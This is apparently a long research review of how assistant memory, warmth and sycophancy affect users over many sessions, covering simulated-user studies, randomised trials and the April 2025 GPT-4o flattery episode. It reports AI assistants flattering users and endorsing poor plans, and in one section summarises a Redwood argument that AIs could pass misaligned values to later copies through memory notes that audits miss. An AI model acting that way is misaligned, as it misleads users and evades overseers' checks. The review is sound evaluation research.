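All five slowed the drift and none stopped it. In the most successful one, a separate model compared the student's recent symptoms with the opening ones and wrote a fresh correction. Even then the student had lost nearly a third of the original score by the end. (The last column measures the decline from turn 8 onwards, when a remedy could first take effect.)

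If a tester had put an assistant in the friend's place and plotted the student's symptoms, the student would have appeared to get better. The friend was a neutral conversation partner that offered no treatment, so the whole improvement would have been an artefact of the simulation. A simulation of the woman's spring could mislead in the same way. If her doubts about resigning fade over a long conversation, the cause may be the assistant's encouragement or the tendency of the language model playing her to return to its usual agreeable manner. Running the same persona with a neutral partner would give an estimate of the second effect, which the tester could then subtract.

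Multi-session simulators can give the model its persona again at the start of each session, which should help but may not help enough. Based on the published slopes, the uncorrected student lost about 8 points between turns 4 and 8, and a Memora session runs to 16 turns.

Leins and colleagues had no real students for comparison, so it is uncertain how much of the decline is unrealistic. A real person with ADHD might also show fewer symptoms once she had finished describing her day. The reduction with behaviour-specific instructions could come from the better information, from having a model write it up, or both.

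### Does a simulated user react as a person would?

A simulated user who stays perfectly in character may still react unrealistically to the assistant. For sycophancy, the most important reaction is how people respond when the assistant agrees or disagrees with them. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) selected replies from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang then had a model, GPT-6 Luna, write the user's next message and compared it with what the real user had typed. Pushback means doubting or rejecting the assistant's reply, or insisting on one's own position.

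| The assistant's reply | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's position | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| Endorsed a position that a judging model rated incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users objected more when the assistant disagreed with them, while simulated users objected when it was wrong, even if the error supported their side. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument, but the simulated user refuted the belief it was supposed to hold.

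In a test for an echo chamber, this simulated user would keep objecting to the assistant's errors. If the assistant told the woman that her plan to quit without savings was sound, the simulated woman would disagree. The test would then understate a feedback loop that most real users would have let continue. Showing the model examples of real users' reactions did not help, but telling it to use only what the user had shown she knew cut its pushback against endorsed errors from 56.6% to 41.3%.

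The problem varies by model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to agreement and disagreement about as differently as real people did, though on a smaller sample. Both objected far too often overall (Sonnet after 50% of challenges). Huang did not randomise the assistant's replies and used language models for the labelling. Even so, simulators differ enough to justify testing each one before relying on it.

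In customer service the bias is in the opposite direction. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 tasks, such as booking a flight, to the same assistant. The simulators were too polite and gave all their details at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with some simulators. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Using a different model to play the user changed the success rate by up to 9 points, and simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian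 English.

Builders of simulated users know about these habits and try to correct them. The prompt in *MemAudit* (2026) includes "anti-robot rules" that forbid thanking the assistant every turn or being uniformly positive. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) uses a judging model to keep the simulated user from reciting all its facts at the outset. The judge tracks which facts the user hasn't mentioned and prompts it to bring them up later. Prompting doesn't fully remove these habits, though. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message and real ones 12.8. Rewritten prompts changed the averages, but a classifier could still easily tell the two apart, and only changing the model's weights closed the gap. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), which covers 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, also reports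 a large gap and suggests mixing simulators with complementary habits to narrow it.

Simulated users match real ones more closely in some comparisons. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators with detailed profiles rated assistants for maths tutoring and document writing much as people did, with a correlation of about 0.7. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk with four versions of a model and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each person. The simulated users put the four versions in the same order as the real ones did. They were much worse at standing in for a particular person, picking that person's favourite 32.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. People's own ratings and rankings, taken minutes apart, agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

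Kirk and colleagues also found that flattery raised an assistant's chances of ranking first by about the same amount with real and simulated users. Real people preferred assistants that behaved like a friend, but simulated users did not. Simulated users would therefore be poorly suited to testing whether a warm assistant with a long memory draws people in.

Reliance is even harder to simulate. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used simulated users to repeat an earlier experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. When the answer to a college mathematics question sounded confident, people relied on it 90% of the time. One simulator did so 95% of the time, another 5%, and a third never. In a more careful version of the test, the best simulator was still off by 22.5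 points on average. It also estimated the differences between subjects less accurately than a rule that assumed no differences. These were open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Stronger models might do better, but that would have to be shown by comparing them with people.

A simulated user can report that she trusts the assistant more than she did in March and mention that she has stopped calling her sister, but no real relationship has changed. These statements are the simulator's guesses at what such a person would type, so counting them over 60 sessions measures how the simulator behaves rather than how the assistant affects people.

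### A memory with no history behind it

The assistant's side of a simulation can be unrealistic too. Redwood Research's May 2025 post *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* discusses the risk that an AI's notes gradually make later copies of it less aligned. An auditor could try to catch this before release by filling a memory with invented notes. The post argues that this may fail even if the invented memory is as large as a real one, because the invented notes haven't been through the long series of choices about what to write, keep and reuse that produces a real memory.

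A small calculation shows why the length of the chain matters. Suppose that each time the software tidies its notes, an ordinary note has a 95% chance of surviving, and a note such as "User dislikes caveats" has a 98% chance, because the model keeps referring to it. After $n$ rounds, the second kind has become more common relative to the first by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.95}\right)^{n}$$

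After 30 rounds that is about 2.5, and after 100 it is about 22. These numbers are invented, but any steady difference in survival compounds this way. An auditor who wrote a balanced set of notes would miss the effect, and a 30-session simulation would show only its beginning.

The objection applies most strongly to tests that paste in ready-made notes. Memora has the memory software choose what to keep and discard over as many as 1,991 sessions, but what it keeps cannot affect the next conversation. In the mental health simulations, the assistant recorded and deleted notes after every session and used them in the next, so its choices could affect later ones over 60 sessions. A longer run with the same design would answer more of the objection. It would still leave out the selection that users do when they correct or delete a note, or keep returning to a subject because they liked the last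 answer.

The Redwood post is about AIs that deliberately pass values on to later instances, a risk it calls speculative, with no clear example yet. The argument about selection applies equally when there is no such intent, as when a memory fills up with whatever made past answers agreeable.

### Which claims a simulation can support

The assistant's replies in a simulated run are real. If an assistant with memory pushes a stalled user towards long-term commitments, that shows how it behaves given that history, which matters as long as somebody might plausibly type those messages. A researcher could write thirty versions of the woman's spring in which she announces that the friend's offer fell through, hints at it, or never mentions it. The researcher could then run each version through two assistants, one with memory on and one with it off, and count how often each asks whether she is still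 leaving. This comparison measures only the assistants' behaviour, so the simulated woman doesn't need to have feelings.

A failure in simulation is more informative than a pass. Simulated customers made the assistant's job easier than real ones did, so a pass may only mean that the simulated user was cooperative. The share of failing runs also doesn't estimate how often real users meet the problem, because the researchers decide how many simulated users recover, stall or pretend to be well.

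Rankings of assistants are an intermediate case, because simulated users reproduce them only sometimes. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulators, having people do a smaller set that includes easy and hard cases, and reporting whether the ranking holds with people. This is affordable for everyday advice.

Simulations cannot show whether months of use lead people to become surer of a bad plan, lean on the assistant more or see less of their friends, because simulated users have no life outside the conversation to measure. Even a full record of a real person's chats would not show this, because, as Li and colleagues argue in their comparison with social media, it leaves out how she took the answers, who else advised her and what happened outside the conversation. Researchers also cannot apply one standard correction to simulated users' errors, because these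 users were too compliant with a customer service agent but too quick to correct an assistant that agreed with them.

For a suicidal crisis, researchers can't collect even a smaller set of data with real people, as Zhou and colleagues did. They can check simulations against chats that people donate afterwards or sessions in which clinicians play the patient. Min and colleagues built their personas from donated chats. Similar records of how people behaved in the weeks after a real crisis would be the obvious comparison for the scripted recoveries.

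## What have trials with real people over days and weeks found?

Finding out whether an assistant's memory changes its users requires studying real people. Two trials have randomly varied the assistant's memory. Google DeepMind ran one over five days, and the University of Oxford ran the other over four weeks with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Participants in both trials noticed the memory, but it barely changed how they felt about the assistant.

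### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Google DeepMind trial. The analysis covers 992 people who talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics began with what makes a relationship healthy and ended with planning a difficult conversation the person needed to have.

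Each person was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The control group's chatbot started each day with no record of earlier days. For the memory group, a model rewrote a running summary after each session, with one part for facts about the user and one for what they had discussed, and the chatbot received it in its prompt the next day. The survey group's chatbot had a profile from the first day, which a model wrote from the person's answers to a long questionnaire about their personality, values, politics and recent life events. All three groups filled in the questionnaire, so answering it can't explain a difference between them.

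After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. To separate the effect of memory from the effect of coming back every day, the researchers fitted a model of roughly this form:

$$\text{closeness} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 (m \times t)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the memory group and 0 for the control group, and $t$ counts the sessions after the first. The full model also has terms for the survey group and for differences between individuals. $\beta_2$ is how much closeness grows per session without memory. $\beta_3$ is the extra growth when people return to a chatbot that remembers them. This is an interaction effect, the part of a change that appears only when two causes are present together.

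Closeness grew by 0.15 of a step per session without memory, and memory added 0.03, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over the five sessions, a typical user moved up about 0.6 of a step without memory and about 0.7 with it. Given the published standard error, the true effect of memory could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.09 of a step per session. The upper figure would make closeness grow about 60% faster than it did without memory.

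The researchers report that closeness grew by $d = 0.19$ per session. They divided by the variation left over after allowing for each person's usual level, about 0.8 of a step, so this is not quite the standard effect size. People differed from one another by much more, a little under 2 steps judging by the standard errors. Relative to that spread, the growth over all five sessions is about $d = 0.3$.

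### Which differences survive correction

A trial that tests twenty outcomes at the usual 5% threshold will produce one false positive on average if the treatment has no effect. Akbulut and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of tests on the outcomes they had registered in advance, and none of those showed an effect of memory. They also explored other outcomes without this correction, and the more interesting differences are all among these. In the table, $p$ is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if memory had no effect.

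| Outcome | Memory group against control | Registered in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra growth in closeness per session | $d = 0.03$, no effect | Yes |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | $d = 0.05$, no effect | Yes |
| Workable suggestions accepted | $d = 0.17$, $p = 0.027$ | No |
| Extra growth in personal disclosures per session | $d = 0.08$, $p = 0.011$ | No |
| Willingness to act on advice after the first session | $d = -0.35$, $p = 0.003$ | No |
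| Agreement that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | $d = -0.23$, $p = 0.003$ | No |

The results on accepted suggestions come from a task after the last session, in which participants listed uses for a paperclip and expected a bonus for each one that was physically possible. They could open a window with twenty suggestions from an AI assistant, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more workable suggestions than the control group. This difference is not significant after correcting for even two comparisons (memory against control and survey against control), because $2 \times 0.027 = 0.054$, which is above 0.05. Even a real difference would not be worrying, since it was sensible to use workable suggestions.

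The impossible suggestions are a better test of overreliance, and memory made no clear difference on that test. But some of them are not obviously impossible. For example, the researchers counted using a paperclip as a compass needle as a wrong answer, but a magnetised paperclip can serve as one. This probably makes the measure noisier and a small effect harder to find.

The disclosure result is more worth following up. A model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts about themselves that people put in their messages. The count rose in every group, but faster when the assistant had memory, mostly through opinions and personal experiences. Averaged over the sessions, it was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just misses significance after correction ($p = 0.052$). People whose assistant had memory did not describe their conversations as any more intimate. If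 the difference is real, it could compound, because what a user discloses in one session can be saved as a note for later ones.

After the first session, people in the memory group were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. This is the largest of the exploratory differences, but it can't be an effect of memory, because there was nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist advice from a chatbot that seems to know them too early. That could explain the similar gap in the survey group, whose chatbot already had information about them, but not the gap in the memory group. In a footnote they offer a more likely explanation, that both personalised chatbots had different instructions from the control chatbot. The memory group's chatbot was told to personalise its replies with information that did not exist yet.

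Participants in all groups became more willing to act on advice over the sessions, and the memory group didn't catch up significantly faster. So the instructions may also have influenced every later result. To isolate the effect of memory, a trial would need a control group whose chatbot has the same instructions but an empty summary.

One effect of personalisation, from the survey, did survive correction. After the five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable than before asking other people for personal advice. The survey group stayed as comfortable asking friends and experts, and for experts its difference from the control group survived correction. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire feels like a machine, whereas one that recalls past conversations feels more like a person and so competes with friends. But comfort also fell in the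 control group, whose chatbot recalled nothing, so memory isn't needed to explain the fall.

### Four weeks with memory and warmth varied separately

A longer trial varied memory alongside something that might matter more, which is how much the assistant behaves like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,026 adults who were representative of the UK population. Each of them talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. (Several of the researchers also worked on PRISM-X, the comparison of real and simulated users.)

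The researchers changed the behaviour of Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations while it ran. A multiplier $\lambda$ set the strength. At $\lambda = 1$ the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed investment in the user. At $\lambda = -1$ it was cold and formal. They used steering instead of a prompt instruction, which would have been simpler, because a participant could have undone the instruction. When simulated users asked prompted models to act more like a tool, the models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about 4 points out of 10, while the strongly steered model's score moved by less than 0.25.

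The researchers randomly and independently assigned each participant one of five values of $\lambda$, memory on or off (whether the AI could access their earlier chats), and either personal topics or UK policy debates. This let them estimate the effect of each factor separately. The table compares the warm versions ($\lambda$ above 0) with the cold ones ($\lambda$ below 0), and memory on with memory off. All scales run from 0 to 100.

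| Outcome | Warm against cold | Memory on against off |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | +7.4 | no effect |
| Engagingness | +5.4 | no effect |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 |

Memory also had no detectable effect on helpfulness ratings, emotional health or social health. On attachment, Kirk and colleagues report that memory improved some markers of the relationship over time but made no difference to most measures. They measured attachment through sadness when conversations ended, feeling understood, relying on the AI and feeling comfortable sharing personal information. Warm behaviour raised all four, with feeling understood rising by as much as 10 points.

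The two effects of memory in the table held up after correction for multiple tests. Both are small compared with the effects of warmth, and the effect on friendship is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 5.5 points. The friendship effect also did not grow over the twenty sessions. People's sense of whether the AI was a friend or a tool formed within the first week and then stayed about the same. If the effect depended on how much the AI had stored, it should have grown, so it looks more like a reaction to being remembered at all.

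The effect on perceived consciousness is larger than the effect on warmth, and perhaps easier to understand, since people associate remembering yesterday's conversation with having a mind. The assistant's design helped to cause this change in users' beliefs. Whether the change harms anyone depends on how people act on the belief, which the trial did not track.

People noticed the memory, so the weak results have another cause. With memory on, 83.6% thought the AI had personalised its replies to them. But so did 33.0% of those with memory off, and people rated the warm versions as more personalised even when the AI had no record of them. Friendliness alone may make people feel known, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion of personalisation may partly explain why real memory added so little.

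### What repeated use does without any memory

In the DeepMind trial, people felt closer to a chatbot that kept no memory of them from one day to the next. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial on sycophancy, described in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, with 1,364 adults in the United States over three weeks. Three groups discussed a personal dilemma with GPT-4o in each of 12 sessions, using a version that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no AI conversations. The software in this trial also erased the chat history after every session.

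Agreement could do harm in these dilemmas, which included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep. Before the trial, most people preferred taking such problems to close friends or family over taking them to an AI. That preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral version ($d = 0.19$). People using the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70, $d = 0.20$), but they did not spend less time with other people.

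The woman in the savings example might respond in the same way. If every few days her assistant applauded her plan to resign, she might see her sister as often as before but find the conversations less rewarding, because her sister asks awkward questions. This effect would not depend on any stored note.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe the shift towards AI advice as emerging early and persisting, so it did not build up steadily over the three weeks. Participants' feeling that the AI understood them did grow in both the sycophantic and the neutral groups, and it rose more steeply with the sycophantic version, although the AI had no memory of earlier sessions. Ratings such as mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether the effects would intensify over months.

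This trial is important for interpreting the other two because users still remember their conversations when the assistant's memory is switched off, and their attitudes to the assistant can change between sessions. Comparing memory on with memory off therefore measures only what the software's memory adds to the user's own. Testing whether months of use are good for people requires a comparison group that uses the assistant less or not at all.

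### Repeated use does not always bring people closer

The trials found changes in different directions. Closeness rose over five days in the Google DeepMind trial, and feeling understood rose over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell faster with the warm versions. The warm versions also became less engaging with every session while the cold ones became more engaging, so the warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 points by the twentieth.

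Several differences between the trials could explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants picked a personal dilemma for each session and exchanged at least seven turns. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed UK policy, and all of them had shorter conversations with an older, open model. Five days may also be too short for novelty to wear off. The only finding the trials share is that people's reactions to the first session poorly predict their reactions to later ones.

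One kind of attachment did grow in the UK trial. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week across all conditions, and faster with the warm versions. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be a reaction to the end of the study. At that point they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did.

To judge whether 44% is high, the researchers ran a second trial, in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later, and 28% said goodbye. Some people seem to be polite to machines even after one chat, and a month of use may have added 16 percentage points. Both trials drew on the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between them, so this comparison is weaker evidence than those within each trial.

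Without such a comparison group, growth over sessions can be misleading. In the DeepMind trial, the topics became more personal over the days, which could make people feel closer to any conversation partner. People also get used to answering the same question every day, which could change their answers. Every group in that trial talked to a chatbot, so the data cannot separate these explanations from an effect of repeated use.

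The same limit applies to the four-week experiment that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran in 2025, which *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises. Participants used a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had different types of conversation with it. Both the mode and the type of conversation influenced how emotionally dependent people became and how problematic their use was. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or who felt more socially drawn to it, became more dependent. The experiment did not compare people who used a chatbot with people who did not. It also did not test whether memory made a difference.

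*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a chatbot that coached people to exercise. People trusted the empathetic version more, but the plain version's average weekly ratings remained competitive. The paper describes this as consistent with the idea that continued exposure builds rapport even when empathy has no strong effect. Together, these findings make repetition a serious alternative to memory as an explanation for what happens over many sessions.

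### Why memory may have added so little

Neither trial's memory held much. By the fifth day, the DeepMind summary covered four conversations, at most 80 minutes in total. The UK trial's memory eventually covered perhaps two or three hours. By contrast, the people who donated their chat histories for Min and colleagues' mental health simulations had a median of 364 sessions each. If effects build up as notes accumulate, these trials covered only the start of that buildup.

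The memory may also have been too shallow to matter. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, the chatbot remembered data from a ring that participants wore. Some found it too literal because it restated changes from a single day, and they wanted it to make connections across days, such as a walk followed by better sleep. Participants with and without this memory wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations. People who hope for or fear an assistant that knows them may have in mind more than a thin summary.

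The DeepMind chatbot had instructions to tailor most of its replies to the user, but subtly and without saying that it had a summary. That is a reasonable design, but probably more discreet than some products. It also leaves out some of what makes memory noticeable, such as an assistant opening by asking how yesterday's conversation with a friend went.

Assigned topics further weaken the effect of memory. Much of memory's value, and much of its risk, comes from people returning to unresolved matters. The woman with the savings account keeps returning to the question of her job, and the assistant's notes influence each conversation. In the DeepMind trial, the topic changed every day, and the chatbot had instructions to keep to that day's topic. In the UK trial, half the participants discussed government policy, where notes on their earlier opinions might matter but notes on their lives would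 not.

Trials that pay everyone to attend the same number of sessions can't detect whether memory changes how much people use an assistant or what they use it for. Google DeepMind's participants earned 20 dollars an hour, received up to three reminders to complete each session and had to leave the study if they missed one. The groups dropped out at similar rates. In ordinary use, memory might have its largest effect on whether people come back, how long they stay and what they bring to the assistant instead of to somebody else. If memory doubled how often people sought advice without changing how each conversation affected them, these trials would still find no effect.

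The hardest limit to overcome in these trials is their short length. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, for about a year. It reports that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Because this was a survey rather than a trial, people whose friendships were already fading may have turned to chatbots more. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people completed the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. A year of real use includes many people who quit, unlike a five-day trial with reminders.

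Longer use might strengthen the effect of memory, or people might stop noticing it, just as they tired of the warm chatbot. Paid participants might also watch the assistant more closely than ordinary users do, which would exaggerate small effects.

### The trials did not grade the advice

In benchmark tests, memory often makes models more sycophantic or leads them to wrong answers. These trials seem to contradict that, but they measured how participants said they felt about the assistant and what they said they believed. Nobody reports checking whether memory made the assistant's advice less honest or less sound.

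People's own ratings are a poor substitute. Participants in Google DeepMind's study found the chatbot's behaviour equally appropriate in all three groups. But if the woman in the savings example used a chatbot with the same instructions, it would advise her to keep her money within reach without mentioning the outdated note behind the advice. She might find the answer cautious and sensible and rate it highly, because she could not see that it depended on a mistake.

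The sycophancy trial offers a way to estimate how much memory should affect people, if it does so by making assistants more agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a model designed to affirm users with one whose affirming language a second model had removed. The difference produced effects of about $d = 0.2$. Memory would presumably change an ordinary assistant by less than that difference. If it changed the assistant by a quarter as much, and people responded in proportion, the effect would be about $d = 0.05$. The DeepMind trial aimed to detect effects of $d = 0.3$ or more, so it would very probably have missed this one. The assumption of proportional response is crude, but the estimate shows that benchmarks could correctly measure a change in an assistant's answers while trials detected no effect on people.

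A small average effect can also conceal a large effect on a few people. Neither trial was designed to find rare, severe harms.

### The case that memory matters less than feared

A simpler interpretation is that memory has little effect on people. Two teams used different models, different kinds of memory and different lengths of time, and both found no effect on how close people felt to the assistant or how appealing they found it. If being remembered created strong bonds, an effect should have appeared at least in the DeepMind trial, where people discussed their closest relationships and could tell that the chatbot knew them.

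Akbulut and colleagues point to similar results in studies of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political arguments to a person's demographics or initial views had a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and the rhetorical strategy in its prompt. But earlier work by Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more influential, so the evidence is mixed.

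In the DeepMind trial, people in the memory group were less inclined than the control group to say that seeking advice or care from chatbots is acceptable. The usual fear is that memory encourages dependence, and if it did so strongly, one would expect the opposite. Both results are exploratory, though, and the chatbot's different instructions could account for them.

This interpretation is probably right about people's feelings toward the assistant over a few weeks. Warmth had several times as much effect as memory on whether people saw the AI as a friend, and repeated use changed people's feelings even when the AI had no memory. A developer worried about emotional attachment would do better to look at the assistant's manner before its memory.

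The interpretation is much weaker for the quality of advice and for influence on what people decide. Kirk and colleagues collected data relevant to influence by having participants discuss moral dilemmas with the AI every week, as well as whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers are keeping these results for a separate paper. The results could show whether an assistant that remembers a person is better at changing her mind.

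## How can a change in behaviour be traced to memory and not to a new model?

On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations instead of only a list of saved facts. Two weeks later, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. If a subscriber noticed on 26 April that the assistant had started praising everything she wrote, either change could have been the cause, and she could not have told which from the answers.

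OpenAI has published the dates of changes to ChatGPT's memory in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, since updated) and of changes to the model in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Change to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 10 April | Memory covers all past chats for Plus and Pro subscribers |
| 24–25 April | The new GPT-4o reaches users |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
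| 28–29 April | OpenAI restores the previous GPT-4o |
| 3 June | Free users start to get a lighter version of the new memory |

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the April update to GPT-4o changed both the model and when it saves memories. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI also wrote that stored memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that there was no evidence of a broad increase.

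That absence of evidence means little, because none of OpenAI's launch checks measured sycophancy. The company had also run a trial comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of other users. Such a trial can show that the model caused a difference, but only in the outcomes it records, which here were ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. People who enjoy flattery would raise all three. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, acknowledges that the company relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions change over time.

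The dates allow a rough comparison between free users and subscribers. In late April, free users got the new GPT-4o without the new memory, while subscribers had both. If flattery rose more among subscribers, the new memory might have worsened the new model's flattery. This would be weak evidence, since subscribers may ask different questions and free users already had the list of saved facts. OpenAI's two posts give no figures for this comparison.

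### Five things that can change at once

The notation $B(M, m, x)$ has three variables, the model $M$, the notes $m$ and the question $x$, but at least five things can change in a commercial product.

- The weights change when the company swaps models, sometimes in the middle of a chat. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models.
- The instructions, settings and routing around the model change more often. In January 2026 OpenAI rewrote the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt, the hidden text that precedes every conversation. The same month it accidentally shortened the time that another version spent reasoning, and it took until 4 February to restore it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that in September 2026 ChatGPT stopped automatically passing subscribers' harder questions to a slower reasoning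 model.
- The memory software changes what it saves and retrieves. An update to GPT-4o in September 2024 had already altered how it added to a user's memory.
- The stored notes grow with every session, even if the company touches nothing.
- The user changes what she asks.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how hard it can be to find the cause of a change in behaviour, even for the company that made the changes. In spring 2026, users complained that the programming agent had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three causes. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March, and added a system prompt line on 16 April that limited final answers to 100 words. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one general decline.

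A bug at Anthropic shows how researchers could mistake another fault for an effect of memory. The code was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after an hour away. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. A user would naturally have blamed the agent's memory, but the notes it carried between sessions were not involved. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its own staff.

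Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that testers should evaluate the whole deployed system, including its routing, memory and rules for involving a person, and not just the model. The whole system is the right thing to test when deciding whether a product is safe to use, but a developer who wants to fix a problem still has to vary the parts separately.

### Splitting a rise of 22 points

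Suppose a tester asks an assistant the same set of questions in four conditions and counts the sycophantic answers. These numbers are invented.

| | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 24% |
| New model | 30% | 42% |

A user who went from the old model without memory to the new model with it saw sycophancy rise by 22 points. Write $M_0$ for the old model and $M_1$ for the new one, and leave out $x$, since the questions never change. The rise has three parts:

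$$\text{model} = B(M_1, \varnothing) - B(M_0, \varnothing) = 30 - 20 = 10$$

$$\text{memory} = B(M_0, m) - B(M_0, \varnothing) = 24 - 20 = 4$$

$$\text{interaction} = B(M_1, m) - B(M_1, \varnothing) - B(M_0, m) + B(M_0, \varnothing) = 42 - 30 - 24 + 20 = 8$$

If the effects of the two causes simply added up, the last cell would be 34%. The other 8 points appear only when the new model reads the notes, so any division of all 22 points between the two causes assigns those 8 arbitrarily.

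The order of release often determines how much of a change is attributed to memory and how much to the new model. If memory is released first, as it was in April 2025, sycophancy rises from 20% to 24%, then to 42% with the new model, and a before-and-after comparison attributes 4 percentage points to memory and 18 to the model. If the model had been released first, the same comparison would have attributed 10 points to the model and 12 to memory.

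When choosing a fix, how much each step would lower the current rate matters more than how the rise is split between causes. Starting from 42%, switching off memory removes 12 points and restoring the old model removes 18. Those add up to 30, more than the whole rise, because both figures include the interaction between memory and the new model. A company can therefore truthfully say that withdrawing the model fixed most of the problem, but it would be wrong to infer that memory played a minor part.

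The size of an interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. If the last cell were 36%, memory would add 4 points under the old model and 6 under the new one, an interaction of 2 points. But memory would multiply the rate by 1.2 under both models, so there would be no interaction on the ratio scale. The comparison of newer and older models by Mao and colleagues had the same ambiguity, and here too points are usually the better choice.

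Models differ in how they respond to notes. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a memory profile made GPT 4.1 Mini more sycophantic but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1. Replacing GPT 4.1 Mini with GPT 5.1 would produce a negative interaction between model and memory, because the new model would remove most or all of the harm the profile caused. An upgrade can therefore make a memory problem disappear even if the memory is unchanged, and the next upgrade could presumably bring it back.

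### Pinning the model

A pinned model is a version that stays unchanged for the length of a study. If the weights and the rest of the setup are constant, a change in the answers must come from the notes or from the user. Jain and colleagues pinned their model by sending every message to a dated version of GPT 4.1 Mini through the API during the two weeks in which they collected chats. The four-week UK trial of warm and cold assistants used an open model, whose weights the researchers could keep themselves.

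Outside researchers can't keep a consumer product on one version of a model. ChatGPT offered GPT-5 from August 2025 and dropped it in February 2026, so a one-year study that began at its launch would have lost its model halfway through. The API kept the model for longer but lacks the product's memory. Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model can change while its name stays the same.

Pinning the model also measures the effect of memory on that model only. In the invented example, a study pinned to the old model would correctly report that memory adds 4 points, but by the time it came out, users would be on the new model, where memory adds 12.

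### Replaying one memory through two models

A tester can cover all four combinations of model and memory by asking the old and new models the same questions, first with the same frozen memory snapshot and then with no memory. The tester doesn't have to wait through months of use if someone has saved a snapshot and can still run the old model. Jain and colleagues did roughly this when they gave the same students' chats to five models.

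The method works best for a company comparing two versions of its model before release. The company could run the outgoing and incoming models with the memories of consenting users and measure how the model change interacts with memory before any user is exposed to it. OpenAI now includes sycophancy tests in its launch checks, but without real memories in the prompt, such tests cover only the left-hand column of the table.

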